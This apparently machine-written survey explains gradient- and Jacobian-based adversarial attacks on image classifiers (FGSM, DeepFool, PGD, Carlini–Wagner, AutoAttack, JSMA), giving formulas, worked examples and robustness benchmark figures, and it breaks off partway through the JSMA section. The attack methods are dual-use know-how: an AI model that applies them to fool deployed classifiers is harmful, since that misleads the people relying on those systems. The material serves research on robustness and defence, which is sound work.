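# Gradient-based and Jacobian-based adversarial perturbations, and the local linearity of deep networks

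## Classifiers, input gradients, Jacobians and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it when it had labeled the original correctly. The best-known cases are photographs. For example, a neural network correctly labels a picture of a dog, then labels it an ostrich after a change too faint for a person to see. Attackers usually compute such changes from derivatives, which give the rate at which the network's output would change if each pixel became a little brighter, and adjust the pixels accordingly. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces adversarial examples against linear spam filters back to 2004 and credits two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, with independently discovering the gradient-based method in 2013.

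Nobody has solved the problem since. The most robust model for small colour images listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) correctly classifies 93.6% of unchanged images, and 75.28% once an attacker may shift every pixel value by about 3% of its range. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on the unchanged images. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Much of the argument is about whether a deep network, despite its nonlinear parts, responds almost linearly to small changes to a given input. Derivatives describe that kind of response, so the same few quantities appear in the attacks, the explanations and many of the defences.

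### From pixels to a loss

A computer stores a grayscale image as one number per pixel and a colour image as three, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Call this list of d numbers x. A classifier is a function that takes x and returns one number per class, the logits z(x). The class with the largest logit is the classifier's answer. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1,

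p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

which researchers treat as probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The loss L then measures how bad the answer is, given the correct class y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −ln p_y, which in this example is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

The network's layers map x to z. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed function of one variable, the activation function, to every entry. Without activation functions, all the layers together would amount to a single linear map plus a constant. The most common activation function is the ReLU, max(0, u), which has two straight pieces that meet in a kink at zero. The sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the softplus, ln(1 + exp(u)), are smooth and have no straight pieces. The softplus looks like a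 ReLU with a rounded corner.

Three datasets recur in this literature, and *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) describes all three as standard. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny colour pictures of animals and vehicles, and ImageNet contains photographs, which most networks process at 224 by 224 pixels.

| Dataset | Image size | Input values (d) | Classes | Entries in the Jacobian |
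|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, gray | 784 | 10 | 7,840 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 30,720 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | 150,528,000 |

### Two gradients and a matrix

The loss depends on both the image, x, and the network's weights, θ. Training lowers the loss on a fixed set of images by moving the weights against the gradient ∇_θ L. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and uses the input gradient, ∇_x L, a vector with one derivative for each of the d input values. Backpropagation computes both gradients. A forward pass computes the output and stores the intermediate values, then a backward pass applies the chain rule from the output towards the input.

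The Jacobian J keeps the classes apart. Its entry J_ij is the derivative of logit i with respect to input value j, so row i is the gradient of one logit. For the cross-entropy loss the chain rule links the two objects in one line:

∇_x L = Jᵀ(p − e_y),

where e_y is a vector with a 1 in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. With the three probabilities above and the first class correct, the input gradient is −0.335 times the first row of J, plus 0.245 times the second, plus 0.090 times the third. Following it raises the loss by pushing the correct logit down and the others up, mostly the nearest rival. The formula also has an awkward consequence. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, p − e_y is close to zero, and the input gradient is then tiny however large the entries of J may be.

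A backward pass computes the gradient of one number, or of one fixed weighted sum of numbers, with respect to every input value. One pass from the loss therefore gives the whole input gradient, while a pass from a single logit gives one row of J. The full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, which means ten for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Building it column by column would take one pass per input value, or 150,528 for ImageNet.

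*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Baydin and colleagues, 2015) reports that each backward pass takes a constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function, always below 6 and typically 2 to 3, whatever the number of inputs. The paper also gives timings for a thermodynamics formula with 50 variables. Computing the full gradient with a backward pass took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the formula, while estimating it by nudging each variable in turn took 28.63 times as long. The backward pass needs extra memory because it uses stored intermediate values. A full Jacobian can take less time than the number of passes suggests, because software can run many passes in parallel. In a demonstration in the documentation of JAX, a library for numerical computing, 128 backward passes took 70.5 milliseconds one after another and 3.46 milliseconds as a batch.

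### The linear prediction and its error

Let δ be the change an attacker makes to x. If the loss is smooth enough, Taylor's theorem gives

L(x + δ) = L(x) + ∇_x L(x) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms.

The first two terms on the right are the linear prediction. The equivalent for the logits is z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + Jδ. H is the Hessian, the d by d matrix of second derivatives, and Hδ is, to first order, the change in the gradient when the input moves by δ. The gradient at x stays accurate along the whole path if H is zero there, but becomes inaccurate within a short distance if H is large.

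Every smooth function is nearly linear at a small enough scale, but the linear approximation can fail for larger steps. Suppose the loss has slope 10 and second derivative 100 in some direction. A step of length 0.01 adds 0.1 through the linear term and 0.005 through the quadratic term. A step of length 0.2 adds 2 through each, so the linear term accounts for only half of the increase. We can't tell from the Taylor expansion alone whether the changes that fool a network are small enough for the linear term to dominate, so this has to be measured.

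The Hessian measures the curvature of the loss. For an ImageNet input it would have almost 23 billion entries, but computing its product with a single vector takes only a few passes through the network, as Baydin and colleagues explain. In a ReLU network, the logits are linear between kinks, so the loss curves there only because of the softmax. The gradient jumps when the input crosses a kink, and a Hessian taken at one point does not capture that jump.

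### How large a change is

Researchers use several measures to define a "small" change. Suppose the change to four pixel values is δ = (3, 0, −4, 0), measured in gray levels, where one gray level is one step of an 8-bit pixel, or 1/255 of the range from black to white. The ℓ0 size is the number of values that changed, here 2. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 7. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(9 + 16) = 5, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 4. For colour images, some researchers count changed pixels for ℓ0, so a pixel with three altered channels counts once. The budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use, in whichever norm the experiment specifies.

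The norms can rank the same changes very differently in high dimensions. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can change all 3,072 values by eight gray levels, which gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, also standard on CIFAR-10, allows only 2.3 gray levels per value when spread evenly, but it also lets the attacker change a few pixels much more.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for the ℓ∞ norm based on the limited precision of cameras and image files. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than one gray level, so a classifier has no good reason to react to a change smaller than that in every pixel. But networks do react to changes about that small. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 misclassify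 images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. They also acknowledged that no norm perfectly measures how similar images look to people. Norms are a convenience, but if a change has a small norm, a person would usually still give the image its old label.

### Robust accuracy and the min-max objective

Computing an input gradient directly requires access to the network, which the attacker has in a white-box attack. NIST defines white-box attacks as those in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and says the main reason to study them is that they represent the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

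Robustness is ideally measured as the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed δ. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for very shallow networks. Researchers instead run a specific attack of a fixed size and report robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly. Robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the ideal share, since a stronger attack can lower it, and a badly tuned attack can make a weak model look safe. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore tests models with a fixed set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, and fixes the budget, or maximum size of δ. In ℓ∞, the budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Bunzel finds a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% across the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models and 46.69% across its 30 ImageNet models, which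 are tested at half the CIFAR-10 budget.

Most of these models owe their robustness to adversarial training, which means training on inputs that an attack has changed to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a single objective:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization attacks the current network using gradients with respect to the input. The outer minimization trains the network using gradients with respect to the weights, taken at the changed image. If the outer minimization brought the loss near zero, no change within the budget could fool the network on that data. In practice nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so how robust the network becomes depends on how strong the attack used in training is. Mądry and colleagues' networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST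 and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

### The search of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They chose a wrong class t for an image x and looked for the shortest δ, in the ℓ2 norm, that would make the network assign t to x + δ while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. Stated like that, the problem is hard to attack with calculus, because "the network assigns t" is either true or false and has no slope. They replaced the condition with a penalty:

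minimise c‖δ‖₂ + L(x + δ, t), with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The loss is small when the network favours t, and the constant c controls how heavily the size of δ is penalised. If c is very large, the best δ is zero and the label doesn't change, while a very small c changes the label but may make δ longer than necessary. So they solved the problem for different values of c. The largest c that still produces the label t gives the smallest change, although they wrote "minimum c".

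The solver was box-constrained L-BFGS, where the "box" is the limit on pixel values. L-BFGS is a quasi-Newton method that estimates curvature from how the gradient changed over its last few steps, without building the Hessian. The method was slow because each step needs a new input gradient and each image needs several complete runs. The result only approximates the shortest change, because the loss of a deep network has many local minima.

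Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of their changes by the root mean square over pixel values, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by √d. On MNIST, the average ranged from 0.058 to 0.14 depending on the model, or roughly 15 to 36 gray levels. For AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, the average was 0.0065, or less than two gray levels.

Random noise did far less damage. One set of altered digits, with a distortion of 0.063, reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%. The accuracy is zero by construction, because the search continued until each image fooled that network. More surprisingly, the same images often fooled other networks, and did so more often than much stronger noise. Those networks included some with a different architecture and some trained on different data, so an accident of one training run would not explain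 the errors.

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the networks' nonlinearity caused adversarial examples. Many stacked nonlinear layers can produce a function that changes sharply over short distances, and a network that classifies nearly all test images correctly but misclassifies images very close to them seems to be such a function. They pictured adversarial examples as rare "pockets" in the input space, which an optimiser can find but random sampling almost never hits. On this view, the remedy would be to make the function smoother. They therefore computed, layer by layer, an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input.

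The bound was a weak explanation. In reading-group notes from November 2014, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi objected that it was only an upper bound on the constant, and that the constant describes the whole input space, while the puzzle concerns the neighbourhood of particular images. A network can have a large upper bound and still be perfectly stable near all of those images.

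The 2013 results already contained a more serious problem for the idea that adversarial examples lie in pockets created by a network's nonlinearity. Some of the MNIST models that Szegedy and colleagues fooled were softmax classifiers with no hidden layers. The logits of such a model are exactly linear in the pixels, so they cannot form pockets. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues concluded instead that linear behaviour is the main cause. They offered as evidence the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single gradient step.

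## Attacks that follow the input gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one input gradient and uses it to make the whole change to the image. This works best if the gradient stays roughly the same between the original image and the altered one. If it might not, an attacker can take a smaller step, compute a new gradient there and continue, but each new gradient requires another forward and backward pass. Later attacks use from two or three gradients per image to many thousands, and differ mainly in how far they move the image with each one. Their results give indirect evidence of how far from the original image a linear prediction based on the gradient stays accurate.

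### The best single step

Suppose the loss is linear near x, so that adding δ to x changes the loss by g·δ, where g = ∇_x L(x). The attacker wants the δ that maximizes g·δ with norm at most ε. The best δ depends on which norm is used.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each input value can change by up to ε, independently of the others. Changing value i by δ_i adds g_i δ_i to the loss, and this is largest, at ε|g_i|, when δ_i = ε·sign(g_i). The largest total increase is therefore ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, or ε‖g‖₁.

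Under an ℓ2 limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·δ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points in the direction of g. The best change is therefore the gradient scaled to length ε, δ = εg/‖g‖₂, which gives g·δ = ε‖g‖₂.

Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker has a total change of ε to divide among the input values, and each unit of change to value i gains |g_i|. The attacker gains the most, ε‖g‖_∞, by putting the entire change into the value with the largest |g_i|.

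In all three cases the gain is ε times the dual norm of g, defined as the maximum of g·v over all v of norm 1 or less. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms are dual to each other, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, give a single formula for any ℓp limit:

δ_i = ε · sign(g_i) · |g_i|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

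With q = 1 this is the sign step, and with q = 2 it is the normalised gradient. As q grows, the share of the budget given to the input with the largest derivative approaches the whole. For g = (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the three steps are as follows.

| Limit on δ | Best δ | Gain in the linear loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 |
| ℓ2 | (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) | 0.1 × 3.20 = 0.32 |
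| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 |

The ℓ∞ step gains the most because an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows the largest changes. Its δ has a Euclidean length of 0.17. The sign step also discards the sizes of the derivatives, so the third value moves as far as the first, although its derivative is one sixth as large.

Real losses are curved, but *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) uses a Taylor expansion to prove that the sign step and the normalised gradient come within an error of order ε² of the best possible change in the loss. Halving a small ε therefore cuts the error to about a quarter, although the proof does not give the size of the error at 8/255 or any other budget used in practice.

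### FGSM

FGSM is the ℓ∞ step applied to a network's loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y)).

To aim for a particular wrong class t, the attacker subtracts the sign of the gradient of L(x, t) instead. Either way, the attacker relies on one gradient for the full distance ε.

For logistic regression with two classes, the sign step is the most damaging change within any given budget. The loss is curved, but it depends on the image only through the linear score w·x + b, and it always rises as the score moves toward the wrong class. The sign step moves the score as far in that direction as the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. The argument doesn't hold for more than two classes, even in a model without hidden layers, because a single change usually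 can't line up with the weights of every class at once.

The fast gradient sign method produced high error rates on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1.

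These budgets are larger than they may seem. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, or about 64 gray levels. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this budget by noting that MNIST pixels amount to "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits. They had preprocessed the CIFAR-10 images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so ε = 0.1 there is a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the pixel range.

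These error rates are good evidence that the gradient at x points in a harmful direction, but weaker evidence that linear behaviour is the cause, because an error rate at one large ε doesn't show whether the loss rose linearly as the perturbation grew to that size.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ε from 2 to 128 gray levels. At the smallest values of ε, FGSM halved top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first choice is correct. Accuracy then stayed roughly constant until ε reached 32, and fell slowly to almost zero at 128, where people can't recognise the images either. If the loss had kept rising at its initial slope, the network should have misclassified many more images at 32 than at 2. The plateau suggests that for many images the original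 gradient stops being useful after a few gray levels.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, set out to find the smallest change that alters the label, so their algorithm has no ε to choose. It works with the logits instead of the loss. Let c be the class that the network assigns to the original image. Another class k takes over where z_k overtakes z_c. Near the current point, the linear prediction replaces this curved boundary with a flat one, a hyperplane, and the distance to a hyperplane has an exact formula:

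d_k = |z_k − z_c| / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_c‖₂.

The numerator is the gap between the predicted class's score and class k's score, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which changing the input can shrink that gap. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Compute the logits and their gradients, which are the rows of the Jacobian, at the current point.
2. Compute d_k for every class other than c.
3. Choose the class with the smallest d_k and move exactly that distance in the direction ∇z_k − ∇z_c.
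4. If the label is still c, return to the first step from the new point. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the correct class leads class A by 2 and class B by 1, and the gradient differences have lengths 10 and 2. The distances are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so DeepFool moves toward A, even though B is the network's second choice. In practice the iterations often converge to a point exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02 to push the image across. With only two classes, the procedure is a version of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For other norms, the dual norm replaces the Euclidean length in the denominator. In the ℓ∞ version, the attacker divides the lead by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient difference and steps along the sign of that difference.

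At each iteration, DeepFool steps to the decision boundary predicted by a linear approximation of the network, however far away that boundary is. The predictions must often be fairly good, since the algorithm usually needed fewer than three iterations. A later attack, MALT, chooses its target classes by ranking the wrong classes with a distance estimate similar to DeepFool's.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared three attacks by the Euclidean length of the change divided by that of the image, averaged over the test set.

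| Network and dataset | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS search of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – |

DeepFool slightly improved on the L-BFGS search and was much faster. On the Network in Network model, it took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 seconds for L-BFGS and 0.18 seconds for FGSM.

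The comparison with FGSM is less fair. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM a single ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so easy images received much larger changes than they needed. They also measured the changes by Euclidean length, while the sign step is the best step for the ℓ∞ norm. When they measured both attacks in ℓ∞ on the four smaller networks, FGSM's changes were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's, instead of roughly four to five times. Still, they found that on some datasets FGSM could not fool a network on every image at any ε.

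DeepFool doesn't find the smallest adversarial perturbation either. After the first iteration, it looks for the boundary nearest to the current point, which may not be the one nearest to the original image. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, give this as the reason DeepFool typically perturbs the image more than necessary.

### Iterated FGSM and projected gradient descent

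Kurakin and colleagues extended FGSM in the simplest way, by repeating it with small steps. Each step of their "basic iterative method" computes the gradient, moves every pixel value by one gray level in the direction of its derivative's sign, and clips the result to within ε of the original value. They took 10 steps when ε was 8 gray levels and 20 when it was 16. On Inception v3, the method fooled the network more often than FGSM when ε was below about 48 gray levels, but its success rate did not improve at larger ε.

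"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" also introduced a version of its iterative attack that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another, while this version can make the network classify a dog as an aeroplane. It caused the network to misclassify most images even at fairly small perturbation budgets.

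Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues use it, is the same procedure with a random start:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)) ).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest allowed point. In ℓ∞, projecting means clipping each value separately. If a pixel started at 0.50 with a budget of 0.03, and a step takes it to 0.54, the projection moves it back to 0.53. In ℓ2, the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer than that. PGD starts from a random point x_0 within the budget, so an attacker can run it several times and keep the best result.

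The step size sets how far the attacker follows each gradient before computing a new one. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3, so each step covered a thirtieth of the budget. On CIFAR-10, they used steps of 2 gray levels within a budget of 8.

Attacks that computed more gradients reduced the accuracy of their adversarially trained networks further. The CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty. The MNIST network kept 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 random starts.

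Mądry and colleagues then used PGD to explore the loss inside the allowed region, starting from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The runs ended at many different points, whereas if the loss were linear across the region, they would all end at the corner that FGSM picks. The endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the region, and the changes that led to them were nearly at right angles to one another. Some of these changes had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so they would have lowered the loss if it were linear. As the budget grew, the changes became less correlated with the original gradient. At smaller budgets, however, the loss was often linear enough that FGSM found nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD.

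These end points had very similar losses, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss, and that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand all such attacks. This was a bold conjecture to base on one kind of search, since PGD can't reveal maxima it doesn't reach. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

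Computing the gradient repeatedly can be useful even where a network is exactly linear. One reason is that the input gradient is a mixture of the rows of J, and the mixture changes with the class probabilities even if J stays the same. Roth and colleagues describe another case, in which an attacker wants to change the logits as much as possible in any direction. The best ℓ2 change is then along the leading singular vector of J, the input direction that J magnifies most. The power method converges on this vector by repeatedly multiplying a random direction by J and then by Jᵀ. Roth and colleagues proved that PGD with this objective becomes the power method when its step size is very large. In their experiments, adversarial changes lined up with the leading singular vectors.

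### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the problem of 2013, finding the smallest change that makes the network choose a given class t. They kept the idea of a penalty but replaced the cross-entropy with a difference of logits:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max_(i≠t) z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ ).

With κ = 0, f is positive while some other class scores higher than t, and zero once t scores highest. After that, only the first term affects the optimization, and minimizing it moves the image back towards the original. With a larger κ, the attack continues until t's score exceeds every other class's by at least κ. The constant c, which here multiplies the penalty instead of the size, should be the smallest value at which the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner chose it by 20 rounds of binary search.

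Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after every step can interfere with optimisers whose updates depend on earlier steps, so Carlini and Wagner wrote the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and optimised w without constraints. They used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size to each variable, for up to 10,000 steps per value of c. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent would reduce that change while another grew, then do the reverse. Their ℓ∞ attack instead penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth after each success.

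Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for f on MNIST, and the choice mattered a great deal. For randomly chosen targets, attacks using cross-entropy needed changes about a quarter larger than attacks using the logit difference. Three candidates computed from the softmax probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of images.

Their explanation rests on the observation that the target's logit rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The softmax turns that steady rise into an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the start. For one of the losses, the average slope was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and ½ near the adversarial example, so no single value of c could suit the whole path. However, the correlation is weaker evidence of linearity than it looks.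 The curve y = x², sampled evenly between 0 and 1, has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line, although its slope rises from 0 to 2.

This attack uses each gradient for one short optimiser step out of thousands, so it depends very little on any single linear prediction. It found much smaller changes than DeepFool. When any wrong class counted as a success, the changes had an average Euclidean length of 1.36 against DeepFool's 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. But the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks typically ran 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

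In Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ tests on ImageNet, a single gradient was often enough to move an image out of its correct class but almost never enough to move it into a particular other class. When any wrong class counted as a success, FGSM, iterated FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack all succeeded on every image, with an average change of 0.004, or about one gray level. When the attacker had to reach a randomly chosen class, FGSM succeeded on 2% of images, iterated FGSM on 99% and Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100%. FGSM's success rate in the first test was higher than the plateau that Kurakin and colleagues saw on the same network, probably because Carlini and Wagner searched for a suitable ε for each image and counted the easiest of many targets.

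### AutoAttack

By 2020, a researcher testing a defence had to choose an attack, a loss, a step size and a number of steps. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed to remove those choices. Its method, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds.

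Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, or APGD, which adjusts its own step size. The first step has size 2ε, the full width of the allowed region, and each later step also carries over a quarter of the previous move. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on, closer together towards the end. At a budget of 8 gray levels, the step size can shrink from 16 gray levels to an eighth of a gray level. APGD therefore adjusts how far it follows each gradient during the search, whereas ordinary PGD uses a distance guessed beforehand.

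One version of APGD maximises the cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_first − z_third),

where "first" and "third" refer to the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, it is −½. If a network multiplied all its logits by 100, its decisions would be the same and so would the DLR, while the gradient of the cross-entropy would practically vanish. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

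The third attack, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), is Croce and Hein's correction of DeepFool. Like DeepFool, it linearises the decision boundary at the current point in each iteration. It then projects both the current image and the original image onto that flat boundary, and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. The original's projection gets a small weight because the linear approximation is made at the current point and is less reliable further away. Whenever the label changes, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues, which lets it find progressively smaller changes. The version in AutoAttack considers one target class at a time, which avoids computing the full Jacobian for datasets with many classes.

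The fourth is the Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which does not use gradients. It changes square patches of the input at random positions, by about as much as the perturbation budget allows, and keeps the changes that help the attack. Because it makes no linear approximation, useless gradients do not protect a network from it.

Croce and Hein tested the ensemble on 49 deterministic models from published defences. The last column of the table shows how far each attack fell behind the best of the four on the model where it did worst.

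| Attack | Longest move on one gradient | Largest shortfall in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 2ε at first, then shorter | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 2ε at first, then shorter | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | to the predicted boundary, slightly beyond | 59 points |
| Square Attack | uses no gradient | 70 points |

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks failed badly on at least one model. On one CIFAR-10 defence, FAB left accuracy unchanged at 79.28%, while the Square Attack cut it to 20.44%. All four together cut it to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% reported in the original paper. For 48 of the 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the gap was more than 10 percentage points. One model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 31.4% to zero.

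The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step size. Across the 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best ordinary PGD with cross-entropy loss and 54.00% under APGD with the same loss. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' networks fell only slightly by comparison, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. Their conjecture about gradient attacks was therefore roughly right for their own networks. On MNIST, however, the most effective of the four attacks was the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so the conjecture does not cover it.

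AutoAttack became the standard test largely because it needs no tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks, which matched a checklist that Carlini and others published in 2019. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool on RobustBench.

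Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimal test and did not claim it was the ultimate attack. On RobustBench, Croce and colleagues also accept results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against one particular defence. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran AutoAttack without FAB, with 40 steps instead of 100, and on a quarter of the test images. These changes made robust accuracy come out about half a point higher than on the leaderboard.

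Other critics object to the fixed budget. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that at 8/255 the altered images are so distorted that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) presents evidence that rankings based on a single ε are brittle, and proposes ensembles of attacks that look for the smallest change, as DeepFool, FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack do. Once testers have the smallest change for every image, they can calculate the robust accuracy at every budget without running the attacks again. They can also use the smallest changes to compare attacks. AttackBench, the framework behind *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), scores each attack by how close it comes to the smallest change found by any of them, given the same number of forward and backward passes.

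## The Jacobian saliency map attack

Most of the attacks described so far change every pixel a little. An attacker can instead change a few pixels by a lot, which keeps the ℓ0 size of δ small but lets its ℓ∞ size grow as large as the pixel range allows. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced an early attack of this kind, now called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). A saliency map scores each input value by its influence on the output. Researchers had used such maps to visualise what a network responds to, and JSMA uses one to choose which pixels to change.

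### The score

The attacker picks a target class t and, in the basic version, only raises pixel values. For input i, let a_i be the derivative of output t, and let b_i be the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. The score is

S_i = 0 if a_i < 0 or b_i > 0, and S_i = a_i · |b_i| otherwise.

An input feature scores highly if increasing it would raise the target class's output and lower the total output of the other classes. An attacker who wants to lower pixel values reverses both conditions.

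Very few inputs meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs of pixels instead. They add the two pixels' derivatives, α = a_p + a_q and β = b_p + b_q, require α > 0 and β < 0, and choose the pair with the largest α|β|. A pair can therefore qualify even if one of its pixels fails a condition. Suppose three inputs have target derivatives (0.5, 0.8, −0.2) and derivatives summed over the other classes of (−0.3, 0.4, −0.6).

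| Inputs raised | α | β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.27 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.12 |

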